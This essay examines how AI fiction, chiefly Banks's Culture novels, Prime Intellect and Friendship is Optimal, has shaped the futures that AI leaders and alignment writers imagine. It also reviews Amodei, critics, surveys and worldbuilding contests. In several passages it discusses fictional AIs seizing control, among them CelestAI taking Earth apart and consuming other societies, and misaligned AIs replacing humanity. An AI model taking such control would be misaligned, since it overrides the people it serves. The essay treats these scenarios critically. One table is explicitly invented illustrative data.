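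Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* appeared in January 2026 and runs to about 20,000 words (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes it as a sequel to *Machines of Loving Grace*, written to jar people into taking the risks seriously. Two of its section titles also seem to come from fiction. The blogger madplay, in *Dario Amodei’s 《The Adolescence of Technology》*, traces "Player piano" to Kurt Vonnegut's novel about machines that replace human workers, and "Black seas of infinity" to the opening of an H. P. Lovecraft horror story.

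In his 2024 essay, Amodei apologised in a footnote for mentioning a novel. He began the later essay with science fiction, using it to frighten readers or to ask how humanity could survive. His hopes may not have faded, since the first essay assumed that everything would go right and the second was about what could go wrong. Axios reports that he remained optimistic, provided that AI leaders and governments are candid with people and take the threats more seriously.

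The astronomer's question also has no answer in the Culture novels, because Banks chose not to explain how the Culture came about. Readers can learn something from Gurgeh's home life about what a good future might feel like, but very little about how to reach it.

### A utopia off the shelf

Boucher and McAvan ask why a socialist's novels appeal to very rich capitalists. They argue that AI companies are asking people to accept serious disruption now, including the loss of many office jobs, in return for abundance later, and that a famous utopia run by kind machines makes this bargain look more attractive. They call the novels an ideological "readymade", a finished picture of the future that a speaker can use without having to work one out.

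Some critics think the picture of the future in Banks's Culture novels leaves out the politics of power. In the novels, superintelligent machines govern on everyone's behalf, and life is so pleasant that few people ask who put the machines in charge. A company leader who borrows this picture can avoid asking who put the machines in charge and who owns them.

Amodei's closing passage gives them some support. He calls his vision "overdetermined", as though nearly any thoughtful person would arrive at it, and he leaves out the Culture's rulers. But he also says the vision embodies political choices that not everyone will share, and he devotes one of his five areas to government. Nor does he ask people alive today to sacrifice for distant descendants, since most of the benefits he describes would arrive within a decade or so.

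Boucher and McAvan misreport part of Amodei's reasoning. They write that he considers the Culture's values a winning strategy because the Culture uses AI to short-circuit competition and violence. In his essay, the values win because they have moral force, and AI only speeds up a journey that humanity had already begun. He expects people to win the political argument for these values, whereas Boucher and McAvan's account has machines replacing that argument. Critics can fairly object instead that he makes the argument look too easy to win.

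Boucher and McAvan's most serious charge concerns Special Circumstances. They compare it to the "state of exception" described by the German jurist Carl Schmitt, in which a ruler decides that an emergency justifies suspending the ordinary rules. Special Circumstances lies, blackmails and occasionally kills for a society that disapproves of all three. A company leader who believed that only his firm could build superintelligence safely might excuse his own conduct in the same way. This is a reasonable worry about such a leader, but Boucher and McAvan draw the connection themselves and quote nobody in the industry who cites Special Circumstances to justify anything.

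They are more cautious about cause and effect than their title suggests. They say that science fiction does not strictly determine what these leaders do, and they don't believe Silicon Valley is simply trying to turn novels into fact. On their account, then, the companies might well have built the same systems without Banks's novels and used another book to describe them.

A good reply on Banks's behalf is that he put the doubts into the novels himself. He compared the reasoning of Special Circumstances to that of people who ran the gulags, and Gurgeh's story shows how Special Circumstances treats a person it finds useful. Boucher and McAvan largely agree. They think the novels balance utopia and dystopia, and that the billionaires have read them too simply.

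But they also notice that the plots tend to settle the doubts in the Culture's favour. Its critics usually defeat themselves, and its enemies are so much worse that the Culture looks like the only decent choice. Few readers of *The Player of Games*, for example, will be sorry to see the cruel empire of Azad fall. This pattern helps explain how an intelligent reader could finish the book remembering the victory better than the blackmail.

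*Excession* portrays the Culture less favourably. A mysterious object arrives from a far more advanced civilisation, and some Minds use it to lure a brutal species called the Affront into a war it can't win. The object then leaves, and an epilogue reveals that it had judged the Culture unready for contact with something greater. Boucher and McAvan suspect that Musk named his family office after the object because he sees himself as the superior intelligence in the story, though he may just have liked the word.

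## What the stories share and what they leave out

Boucher and McAvan objected that a ready-made utopia lets company leaders avoid explaining who holds power in it. A broader objection is that all three works have narrowed the range of futures people consider. Any story leaves out nearly every possible future, but it narrows its readers' thinking only if they give other futures less thought than they would have without it.

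The futures most at risk are middling ones, in which humanity survives and keeps much of what it values, machines fall well short of solving everything, and the arrangement lasts for generations. A researcher could ask two similar groups how likely they think such a future is, have one group read *Friendship is Optimal* and the other an unrelated novel, and ask again a month later. With invented results:

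| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read *Friendship is Optimal* | 40% | 25% | −15 points |
| Read the unrelated novel | 40% | 38% | −2 points |

The story's effect would be −15 − (−2) = −13 points. Comparing Iceman's fans with everyone else wouldn't isolate this effect, because people who seek out stories about all-powerful machines may already expect extreme outcomes. The researcher should also ask both groups to describe a middling future. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) separates what people can imagine from what they think is likely, and a story could change one without the other.

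### Three worlds compared

| | The Culture | *Prime Intellect* | *Friendship is Optimal* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior minds in power | Many Minds, which sometimes disagree | One | One, CelestAI, who sends copies of herself to other galaxies |
| Can humans become such minds? | They can have themselves transcribed into AIs, but few want to | Nobody in the novel does | Uploads can grow cleverer, but CelestAI stays in control |
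| Human political institutions | Referendums, with one vote for each human or machine affected | None with power over the computer | None that outlasts the emigration |
| Work | Voluntary | Unnecessary, so people invent games and ordeals | CelestAI rewards activities that suit each person |
| Family | People have children. In *Excession*, two lovers each carry the other's child | Caroline and Lawrence both live alone | CelestAI creates friends and partners to order |
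| Religion | The Culture is secular, but some other civilisations are not | The computer does much of what people once prayed for | CelestAI has most of a god's powers |
| Death | Usually chosen, after three and a half to four centuries | Forbidden until the Change ends | CelestAI allows it for very few |
| Other societies | Contact studies them and sometimes intervenes | The computer shuts them down | CelestAI uploads those that count as human and uses the rest as material |
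| Animals | Rarely important to the plots | The Three Laws don't protect them | Lost when CelestAI takes Earth apart |
| Does a middling outcome last? | Yes, in many less advanced societies | No. People get Cyberspace or a wilderness | No. Those who refuse to upload die on an emptying planet |

In all three worlds, machines provide for everyone's material needs and don't need human labour. No human could defeat them by force, and Caroline brings down Prime Intellect only because it listens to her. The public never decides what kind of machine to build. Lawrence and Hanna decide that with their own small teams, and Banks sets his novels long after anyone in the Culture had to make the choice.

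Other similarities are superficial. The Culture still has politics, including a vote on the Idiran War, though a reader who remembers mainly how powerful the Minds are may think that politics has ended there too. On a ship with one Mind and millions of passengers, the passengers could easily outvote the Mind, though they would still depend on it to carry out their decision. Norman argues in *The Culture of 'The Culture'*, a doctoral thesis on the series, that the Culture has moved beyond capitalism and class but kept the functions of a state.

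The machines in all three worlds could also keep people alive almost indefinitely, but only the Culture lets people choose whether to live that long. Norman thinks its citizens alter their bodies to improve their humanity and that they have little wish to transcend it. He also finds the Culture entirely secular, but Banks doesn't assume that every advanced society will be. In *Surface Detail*, several civilisations run virtual hells for their dead, and others fight a simulated war to get the hells shut down.

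Banks even gives Earth a middling outcome in his novella *The State of the Art*, where humanity is neither rescued nor ruined, at least for the time being. A Culture ship visits in 1977, and the Culture decides to leave Earth alone as a control group, so that it can compare us with societies it has helped.

None of the three works shows human institutions restraining superior machines for long, and none follows an economy in which machines do most of the work while people still bargain, vote and strike over who gets the proceeds. These omissions matter more than the number of machines in charge, because many plausible middling futures would depend on that kind of bargaining.

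### Heaven or hell

*Varieties of Doom*, a November 2025 essay, gives an unusually detailed version of the best-known complaint about this fiction. It argues that readers learned from LessWrong's essays and stories together that AI would lead to either heaven or hell, since anything in between would soon collapse into one or the other.

The argument starts with the claim that LessWrong's writers long for an unhurried future in which nobody has to die, and that time is the threat in their stories. Yudkowsky adds in his essays that an AI with slightly wrong values could fill the universe with something boring. In "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), Scott Alexander extends the danger beyond badly designed AI, fearing that competition itself will eventually eliminate everything humans care about.

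At the end of *Friendship is Optimal*, a machine consumes the galaxy and runs a paradise inside itself. The story is nominally horror, but *Varieties of Doom* claims that its main effect is to make readers want pony heaven, or "merging with Prime Intellect or similar". In the resulting plan, as the essay describes it, humanity lives on an allowance from something like CelestAI and invents ever more elaborate games, largely to distract itself from having lost control of its own future.

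The theory of foom, or sudden self-improvement, made this plan seem possible, because a friendly AI that quickly surpassed every rival could end destructive competition for good. Foom was therefore both a path to doom and the best hope for a good future. *Varieties of Doom* argues that this hope faded when progress turned out to depend mostly on computing power, which left little chance for a small group with a brilliant design. People who thought only two endings were possible concluded that ordinary competition would lead to the bad one.

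This is half right as a description of the texts. Williams's and Iceman's stories have almost no middle ground, but Banks's novels have plenty. Yudkowsky's *Failed Utopia #4-2* also depicts a kind of middling outcome, in which everyone is alive and comfortable but separated from their husband or wife. And his idea of heaven is broader than the word suggests. *Varieties of Doom* quotes him welcoming a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't share. It reports that he recently described a good future as one with conscious beings who care about each other and have fun, a description that a great many futures would fit.

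The claim about readers is much less well supported. The essay asserts that Iceman's story makes readers want the world it describes, but cites no evidence about readers. Iceman's readers were divided, and the enthusiastic ones may have wanted something similar before reading it.

The essay is itself a small piece of evidence against a strong effect, because its writer knows this literature intimately and still describes several middling futures. One compares people to American horses, which numbered about 26.5 million around 1920 and 6.7 million in 2023:

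6.7 ÷ 26.5 ≈ 0.25

A similar fall would return the population of the United States to roughly its 1906 level, which is grim but a long way from extinction. In another of the essay's futures, people live on a basic income that covers little more than subsistence. The essay also describes an AI species that replaces us but builds a civilisation perhaps 70% as valuable as the one we might have built. That would be hell for the humans it killed but, according to the essay, far better than a universe of paperclips.

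The chronology weakens the claim that fiction shaped the movement's plans. Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004, eight years before Iceman published *Friendship is Optimal*. Alexander's hope for a single benevolent power came from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and its account of runaway self-improvement. Iceman's story may have made such plans more attractive to people who learned of them later. Showing that it changed the plans would require an example of someone who took up or dropped a project because of it.

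### Theories that leave no middle

*Varieties of Doom* names several works of non-fiction that could have produced the same expectation. One is Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile. He thinks a good future has many ingredients, and that losing even one, such as our dislike of endless repetition, could make the rest worthless. Suppose there are ten ingredients, each scored from 0 to 1. If their value adds up, losing one leaves nine-tenths of the total. If it multiplies, nothing is left:

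1⁹ × 0 = 0

But an AI that delivered nine-tenths of every ingredient would do better:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Even the harsher rule therefore allows a middling future, as long as nothing vital disappears completely. People who expect only a very good or a very bad future must also assume that a powerful AI will completely eliminate whatever its goal leaves out. CelestAI does this to the aliens, but the idea came from alignment theory.

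Alexander's argument removes the middle by a different route. Suppose two equally rich groups each double whatever they reinvest every year. One reinvests everything, and the other first spends a tenth of its wealth on art. After fifty years, the art lovers' wealth as a share of their rivals' is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

Their wealth has shrunk to half a percent relative to their rivals', although they are far richer than when they started. Their way of life ends only if the rivals can seize their property or outbid them for something they need, such as land or energy. So whether a middling future can last depends a good deal on whether law and property rights survive.

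The economist Robin Hanson, whose blog first carried the Fun Theory essays, forecasts an economy run by uploaded human minds in *The Age of Em* (2016). These "ems", as he calls them, can work, copy themselves and run at different speeds. Competition pushes most ems' wages down to about subsistence. Ordinary humans can no longer earn a living, but those who own land or shares can live on the returns. Hanson works out the ems' cities, jobs and friendships from existing social science. The world he describes is harsh but full of ordinary life, so it is neither a utopia nor a dystopia.

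This future was well known in the same circles, and Alexander discussed Hanson's ideas in "Growing Children for Bostrom's Disneyland", so LessWrong's readers did have a detailed alternative. But *Varieties of Doom* interprets Alexander as saying that a perfectly efficient em economy would end free will and possibly higher thought, which turns the alternative back into hell. The essay also argues that Hanson's plan for humans is less plausible than CelestAI's allowance, because people who contribute nothing would probably not be allowed to keep so much capital. Theory could have led these readers to reject the middle even without the stories.

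Hanson's era is also short by the calendar. He thought it might last only a year or two before something else replaced it. But a typical em would think about a thousand times as fast as a human, so two years would feel to it like

2 × 1,000 = 2,000 years

By the ems' own clocks, that would be a longer run than most human institutions have had.

In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a different way for the middle to survive. He notes that in Yudkowsky's picture, AIs want to fill the universe with paperclips and humans want to fill it with Fun. Carlsmith imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who spend their own money on making paperclips. Most of their neighbours would think this a waste, but a liberal society wouldn't stop them, just as it doesn't stop people from collecting stamps.

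Carlsmith stresses that he doesn't expect misaligned AIs to be harmless paperclip makers. He wants to separate the fear that AIs will kill us from the fear that they will use resources for things we find pointless, because we judge the two very differently in ethical terms. A universe that humans shared with harmless paperclip makers would contain far less of what we value than it could, but nobody in it would have to suffer. Banks comes closest to this, with civilisations that want different things and mostly leave each other alone.

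Carlsmith also calls the word "Fun" an "off-putting and under-selling summary of Utopia". He doesn't develop the complaint, and it applies better to the word than to Yudkowsky's theory, which also covers friendship, skill and work that matters to other people. But someone who has heard only the contrast between a future of paperclips and one of Fun could easily suppose that the best we can hope for is a very long holiday, much like the games played on CelestAI's allowance.

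### What research on stories has found

Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, none of whom was studying science or technology. The students found it easy to describe a terrible future with AI, often by naming *Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Their descriptions of a good future were vague and often consisted of robots doing the housework. Fifty of them brought up science fiction unprompted, including seven of the eight who said it hadn't influenced them. Yet most thought the films exaggerated and didn't expect the future to look like them.

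These students lacked a detailed utopia. The alignment community has at least three to argue about, as well as many catastrophes. If stories affect its members in the same way, they should have the most trouble describing futures between utopia and catastrophe. This is only a guess, because the study had no comparison group and measured no effect sizes, and 45 of the 60 students didn't like science fiction.

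Science fiction fans may react differently from everyone else. In Good Authority, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter describe a survey experiment on autonomous weapons with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Calling the weapons "killer robots" made no significant difference to people's views. Asking about science fiction films first made no significant difference either, except among people who had seen a lot of them. Those people were already more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder made them more so. Young and Carpenter don't give the size of the effect in the article. Because the order of the questions was random, the reminder probably did affect the fans, but the experiment doesn't show that films caused their original opposition.

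Other research also suggests that science fiction's effect varies. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues followed a US national panel and found that watching science fiction was related to changes in support for AI only under some conditions. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of research published up to 2025, concludes that the genre's influence depends heavily on context.

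Experiments show that a single story can shift attitudes. *Meaning through fiction* compared people who watched a film with a humanoid robot in a main role with people who watched a control film. Those who saw the robot understood such machines more clearly, which was associated with a stronger sense of connection to them and, in turn, more willingness to buy or use one. The results held two weeks later. *Varieties of Doom* claims a similar effect for *Friendship is Optimal*, but wanting to live inside a computer as a pony is a much bigger change in attitude than being willing to buy or use a robot.

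Stories can also frighten people. For *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Tabi Ward's team gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about an AI risk, such as deepfakes or the design of chemical weapons. They report that every story raised concern. But everyone read a story, so part of the rise may have come from spending a few minutes thinking about AI.

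Some studies look at people closer to the alignment community. *What AI researchers read* reports pilot interviews with twenty AI researchers in Britain about their leisure reading. The interviews suggest that literature influences researchers' choice of careers and research topics, and how they picture future societies. This testimony is useful, but it doesn't show what the same people would have done without the books. The experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought science fiction had the most influence on how the public sees AI, but this is their opinion about what influences other people.

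*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the closest thing to a test on specialists. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about ten of them safety researchers, and randomly assigned each to read one of four non-fiction passages, including a vivid story about the near future and an ordinary news article that served as a baseline. The 87 people who continued past the reading became slightly more concerned about AI risk, but the change was not statistically significant. With only about 22 readers per passage, the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. It is also weak evidence about Iceman's readers, since 77% of the experts had never heard of coherent extrapolated volition or knew only the name.

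None of these studies tested how fiction by Banks, Williams or Iceman affected LessWrong's readers. A study that did, and found them longing for CelestAI's world, would still have to rule out fear of death as the cause. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, a survey of 1,007 people, found that those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their lives mattered were the least likely to approve of mind uploading. It cites earlier research in which people who feared death more were more likely to approve. *Varieties of Doom* similarly says that the typical member of the movement uses this vision of the future to keep the fear of death at bay. Someone that afraid of dying might want to be uploaded before ever hearing of CelestAI. A researcher would need to measure the fear first, then test whether the story strengthens the wish to be uploaded.

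## Methods for imagining futures outside the familiar stories

Several people have thought stock images of the future enough of a problem to design ways around them, whether or not the three stories limited anyone's imagination. Yudkowsky was an early one. According to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*, he coined that phrase in a 2003 talk for the mistake of drawing conclusions about the real world from fiction. He developed the point in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007).

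### One path through the future

When Yudkowsky tried to introduce people to advanced AI, more than half of them first brought up *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He thought they were treating these stories as historical cases without believing them, citing the nuclear war in *The Terminator* as they might cite the fall of an Italian city-state. He once caught himself doing the same. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that brain implants wouldn't make people much smarter, Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then remembered that the character wasn't real.

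His explanation was that novelists can't write "I don't know". In a parody, he sends a hero onto an alien ship with a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20%, and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. A real novelist has to pick one. Suppose she always picks the likeliest option, it always has a 45% chance of being right, and the story needs ten such choices, none of which affects the others. The chance that she gets them all right is

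0.45¹⁰ ≈ 0.0003

or about one in 3,000. People who then debate whether the future will be like her book have skipped the harder job of working out which possibilities deserve attention.

By this standard, Caroline's misery in *Prime Intellect* is not evidence that immortals would despair. Fiction can still help people find out what they want, which is how Yudkowsky used the Culture a year later. But he thought the worst effect of borrowing other people's imaginations was that we stop using our own, and this could distort our wishes as easily as our forecasts. In 2007 he gave fairly general advice, such as to widen one's estimates and ask which questions matter. He described a more specific exercise in January 2009.

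### A world its author would dislike

In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. We should react the same way to a future that improves on our time by as much. Yudkowsky thinks most literary utopias fail because their authors want to reassure readers, and design places where people who share their politics would feel smugly at home.

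So he tried to invent a better world where he would be out of place. Whenever he thought of an arguably good idea that offended him, he added it, but he never deliberately made the world worse. For example, he loved the ideal of science as public knowledge, so his imagined world had no textbooks, and discussing science in public was rude, like telling someone how a film ends.

To his surprise, the result worked better in his imagination than any of his serious proposals, which he realized he had designed to look safe and sane. He started to think that textbooks might take the fun out of science, and that competition might be a respectable motive. But he couldn't invent another world that shocked him as much, and he had published only glimpses of this one.

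Shock is useful for finding ideas and nearly useless for judging them, as Yudkowsky recognised. Most possible changes to the world would be bad, and bad changes are shocking too. Suppose one change in a hundred would be an improvement, and that 90% of improvements would shock us, as would 80% of everything else. The share of shocking changes that are improvements is then

(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.8) ≈ 0.011

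which is hardly better than choosing at random. The work is done by his other condition, that the idea be arguably good, and he was the only judge of that.

### The third column

In *Building Weirdtopia*, the next essay in the series, Yudkowsky turned the exercise into one others could try. He observed that utopias and dystopias both confirm the moral views their author started with. So for each topic, the writer describes a utopia and a dystopia, then adds a "Weirdtopia", which is strange but at least arguably better than the utopia. He wrote all three for science but left the Weirdtopia blank for economics, sex, government, technology and the mind, and readers supplied their own.

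| Topic | Utopia | Dystopia | Weirdtopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Everyone over nine understands evolution and Newton | People find science boring or treasonous | Science is secret, and each person rediscovers it after frightening initiations |
| Government | Well-reasoned debate, then a vote | Tyrants and rigged voting machines | A reader's idea: a randomly chosen president who never knows it, and whose chance remarks become law after the term ends |
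| Economy | Efficient markets, with a business for anyone who wants one | Trade barriers, bad incentives and corporations that exploit regulation | A reader's idea: wealth is shameful, and people admire those who live well on very little |

In an example of the science row, a girl called Ines wonders why children resemble their parents. In the utopia, she reads a good book about it. In the Weirdtopia, nobody will tell her, so she breeds peas for years, notices that traits return in regular proportions, and feels what Gregor Mendel may have felt. She knows far less biology than she would have learned from the book, but she has made a great discovery herself.

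If Ines's brother had an inherited disease, treating him would take much more genetics than she could learn from peas, so someone or something must already have the knowledge. If a closed guild has it, its members hold the power of life and death over everyone else. If a machine has it, Ines lives in the familiar world where machines meet every practical need, except that knowledge of biology is withheld from people. Yudkowsky's Weirdtopia changes how Ines spends her days, but he doesn't say which of these provides for her.

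The idea had already appeared in fiction, too. A commenter pointed out that Neal Stephenson's novel *Anathem* had recently used it, shutting scientists away in monasteries, and readers in a later thread, *Weirdtopias in science fiction*, agreed that the novel and the idea had a lot in common.

The unwitting president is further from the stock images, since the system has no superior machine and a legislature handles treaties and wars. Someone who doesn't know they hold office would also be hard to bribe. But a president who doesn't know that a grumble about parking will become law can't think it over first, and the system requires constant surveillance of that person. The idea is new but not clearly better. Someone in the discussion, apparently Yudkowsky, thought most of the readers' entries were really plain utopias or dystopias, and told people not to stop at their first idea.

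The choice of rows also limits what anyone will invent. Yudkowsky's list has none for family, religion or animals. His utopia for the mind already includes AIs far more powerful than people, which hurt only those who sign a consent form and click "Yes" three times, so anyone filling in the next column starts with those AIs in place. A convincing success would be an idea that several people disliked at first, came to prefer after thinking it through, and couldn't find in a novel.

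### Why utopias put people off

In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reports that he collected utopias from existing books, wrote some more, and had several hundred people rate them. No utopia averaged as high as 4 out of 5. Single features did much better when he asked about them separately. "No one goes hungry" and a world without violent conflict both scored at least 4.5.

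Karnofsky thinks detailed utopias sound dull because they lack conflict, homogeneous because the author describes one way of life, and alien because too much has changed at once. His example is *Walden Two*, a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a planned community where people work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on art, chess and tennis. When Karnofsky considered a summary of the book, each sentence sounded like an improvement, but he still pictured fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain.

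Simple arithmetic helps explain why good features can add up to an unpopular whole. Suppose a description specifies eight customs, each acceptable to 80% of people, and a reader rejects any world with even one custom they can't accept. If dislike of one custom doesn't predict dislike of another, the share of readers who accept the whole is

0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17

An author can avoid repelling readers by leaving a utopia's customs out. The best-rated utopia in Karnofsky's survey was described mainly as a place where everyone was rich, had good friends and could do as they liked. Most respondents were on the political left, yet they preferred this world and rated one built around government very low. But a world described this loosely is hard to picture, so it doesn't move anyone much. Karnofsky saw a trade-off between making a utopia vivid and keeping it from repelling people.

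His remedy in *Visualizing Utopia* is to describe a range of worlds and let readers find a point between the extremes. At one end is today's world without cancer, which nobody would object to but few would find inspiring. At the other, everybody feels the greatest possible pleasure all the time. In between, people make far more ambitious art. In one work, which its audience calls a song, the listener lives through fifty years of someone's life, including a long marriage and a divorce, so that a tune in a bar will have its intended meaning.

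Karnofsky then combines these worlds. Everyone starts in a waiting room with four doors, each leading to a different world, and chooses both a door and a rule for reconsidering. A person might keep a pass code that lets them return at any time, or forget that the waiting room exists and be returned to it after ten years. Anyone can add a new world.

The second rule would have helped AnneMarie, whom Prime Intellect left in endless pleasure because nothing ever interrupted it. After ten years she would have been back in the waiting room, able to think again, unless she had been free to choose a rule with no return. This version improves on the choices in Williams's and Iceman's stories by giving people a better way to leave, but it is still abundance run by machines. Something extremely powerful has to run the waiting room and even stop people who remember it from convincing those who chose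 to forget. Karnofsky reports no survey of this version, so it isn't clear that it avoids the problems he found in the others.

### A contest for 2045

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, ran a *Worldbuilding competition* with cash prizes for imagining good futures. It drew 144 teams from 44 countries. The judges chose 20 finalists, and the first prize was $20,000.

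The rules in the institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes* set every entry in 2045, at least five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The United States, the European Union and China had to be in an uneasy balance, and the world had to have reached 2045 without a major war or catastrophe. Each team wrote two short stories about an ordinary day and a timeline starting in 2022, with two events and a statistic for every year. Teams also had to make a piece of art or music and answer questions about how their world had avoided an arms race, whether wealth had become more or less equal, how long the richest 1% and the poorest 20% lived, and which human rights people had lost.

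These are close to the questions that the three familiar stories skip. Nobody asked Iceman for a measure of inequality.

The four entries below all won prizes. The last is by Wagner's team. Wagner described his own and others' worlds in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*.

| World | What is familiar | What is less familiar |
|---|---|---|
| *To Light*, first prize | A cure for nearly all disease, uploading, life without a fixed end | Tests that reveal what an AI intends before anyone releases it |
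| *Core Central*, joint second | One AI system governs the whole world | A messy route there from rival nation states |
| *Hall of Mirrors*, third | Specialised AI transforms daily life | AGI stays at a distance, and most people can't tell a human stranger from an artificial one |
| World-88, Wagner's team | Superintelligence, developed safely | Voters lend their votes to people they trust, and governments consult betting markets on what policies will do |

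In this sample, the contest produced more new ways of reaching a good future than new kinds of good future. *To Light* is the clearest case. Its author, Mako Yass, said on the institute's *Imagine* podcast that one of his sources was *Terra Ignota*, a series of novels by a historian, which also gave him the dove-shaped drones that deliver medicine in his story. By 2045 his people can live indefinitely in whatever form they like. Before that, researchers announce that a new AI predicts humanity will die out within fifty years of its release. Frightened governments then form an alliance to build a safe AI, a decision unlike anything in the three familiar stories.

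In Yass's future, people can also refuse the medicine and change their minds later, though he considers each death a tragedy and wants everyone else to keep trying to persuade those who refuse. Iceman's CelestAI could describe her own policy in much the same words, so the difference would have to lie in the methods of persuasion.

*Hall of Mirrors* depicts a future much closer to middling. The Future of Life Institute interviewed its author too, and he called it "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive even as fast as it does in his story and for people to handle it well enough to survive.

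Readers of the launch post had expected that kind of trouble. Some thought AGI would transform the world within a couple of years, so no entry could both follow the rules and be plausible. One of the organisers replied that they had wanted to change one thing at a time. Another commenter made a more useful objection. If people in January 2020 had written hopeful stories about Covid, he suggested, they would have made the virus milder and the masks better, and governments that based their plans on those stories would have chosen bad policies. He advised entrants to start from a realistic world and reach the good ending through things people do, however difficult.

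The institute wanted ideas for policy, and said that several of its existing projects had come out of a similar event in 2019. A policy it could trace to an entry would therefore be a fair sign of success, but the institute still describes this as a hope on its contest page. In 2024 it ran another creative contest, *Superintelligence Imagined*, but this time it asked for work about the dangers of superintelligence.

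The Foresight Institute, which also promotes new technology, has continued the hopeful version with its own challenge, set in 2045. It says that picturing a good world in detail helps people see what steps to take now. Its *Existential Hope Worldbuilding* describes the runner-up, *Rising Choir*, as a world where advanced AI and robots are part of everyday life and make people more productive. Judging by that description, *Rising Choir* imagines a familiar sort of abundance.

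Writers at Inkhaven, a residency for bloggers, have exchanged utopias without a prize. In *Should we automate discussion about utopia?*, croissanthology noticed that every one of these posts reacted to someone else's utopia. One lesson the writers had drawn, that we should not separate the sexes, sounds very much like an answer to Yudkowsky's 2009 story *Failed Utopia #4-2*. They were apparently still responding to that story while trying to imagine something new.

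### Pleasant, and still far short

All these methods depend on whether somebody finds a world attractive. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, give a reason to doubt that this is enough. Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill separate Surviving, the chance that humanity avoids a catastrophe that leaves the future almost worthless, from Flourishing, the expected value of the future if it does. Treating the value after a catastrophe as zero, the overall expected value is

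Surviving × Flourishing

Suppose, for illustration, that our chance of surviving (Surviving) is 0.8, and that if we survive we would get, on average, 0.1 of the best achievable value (Flourishing). Multiplying the two gives an expected value of 0.08. Raising Surviving to 0.9 increases this to 0.09, while raising Flourishing to 0.2 increases it to 0.16. If we are much further from the maximum on Flourishing than on Surviving, there is more to gain by improving the futures in which we survive.

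A future can be pleasant to live in and still score badly. Someone uploaded to Iceman's Equestria has an excellent life and no way of knowing that CelestAI took apart alien cities to run Equestria, so they would give that world full marks in Karnofsky's survey.

In a summary for Forethought, the research group that published the paper, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the search for a near-best future to sailing for an uninhabited island. The ship is more likely to arrive if the island is large and close, if the crew navigate well and are trying to get there, or if they can send out scouting boats and not everyone has to land. They conclude that reaching a truly great future will be very hard.

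How large the island is depends on one's ethics. It is large if a few billion good lives are nearly as good as things can get. It is tiny if every further happy life adds as much as the last, because any future that leaves most of the galaxy empty then misses nearly all the value. Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, says that one person's utopia may be far from another's, and would rather people studied realistic futures than utopias.

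*No Easy Eutopia* gives readers a stricter question to ask about any imagined future: what does it leave out, and for whom? It doesn't describe a new future to set beside the Culture. The contest entries and Weirdtopias could be a low-effort way to explore other futures, but they have the drawback Yudkowsky identified in 2007, that they can reveal only what their writers put into them.

### From describing to imposing

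Some people think imagining utopia is dangerous, because anyone who can see paradise clearly may decide that any amount of violence is justified to reach it. Karnofsky suggests this fear may come from the history of Communism and from the philosophers Karl Popper and Isaiah Berlin. He replies that people with strong views about today's laws can be just as ruthless, yet nobody concludes that we should stop discussing laws.

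That is a fair answer, but Yudkowsky's experience suggests the worry has some basis. While inventing his shocking world, he felt drawn to it and began to have doubts about peace and democracy that he thought it best not to finish writing down. He concluded that it was unwise to imagine one's better future in too much detail. He hadn't seen the Culture affect anyone this way, and suspected that the danger was greatest when a world fits a single person too well.

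A founder of the Protopia Futures collective made a different complaint in Salon (2023), that utopias and dystopias both distract people from present-day oppression and from the chance of ending it. The founder still saw value in imagining the future, since the collective responded by working on shared visions of it.

The best reason to continue imagining futures is that people can't choose among futures nobody has described. If machines do most of the work, somebody will have to decide who owns the proceeds, and voters are unlikely to ask for equal shares, as in *To Light*, if they have never heard the idea. Some goals, such as ending cancer, don't need a description for people to want them. Having many descriptions also makes people less likely to mistake one of them for the obvious goal. The Future of Life Institute endorsed none of its winners, and it asked listeners to its *Imagine A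 World* series which world they would prefer instead.

Karnofsky doesn't want anyone to build a utopia from a plan. He expects people to go on improving the world in small steps and keeping what works. Yudkowsky's CEV was another attempt to avoid settling on one picture in advance. Small steps are safer as long as people can go back, which powerful AI may not always allow. People couldn't try Equestria for a year and then reject it, so they would have to judge a choice like that from descriptions written beforehand, preferably by someone other than the company building the AI.
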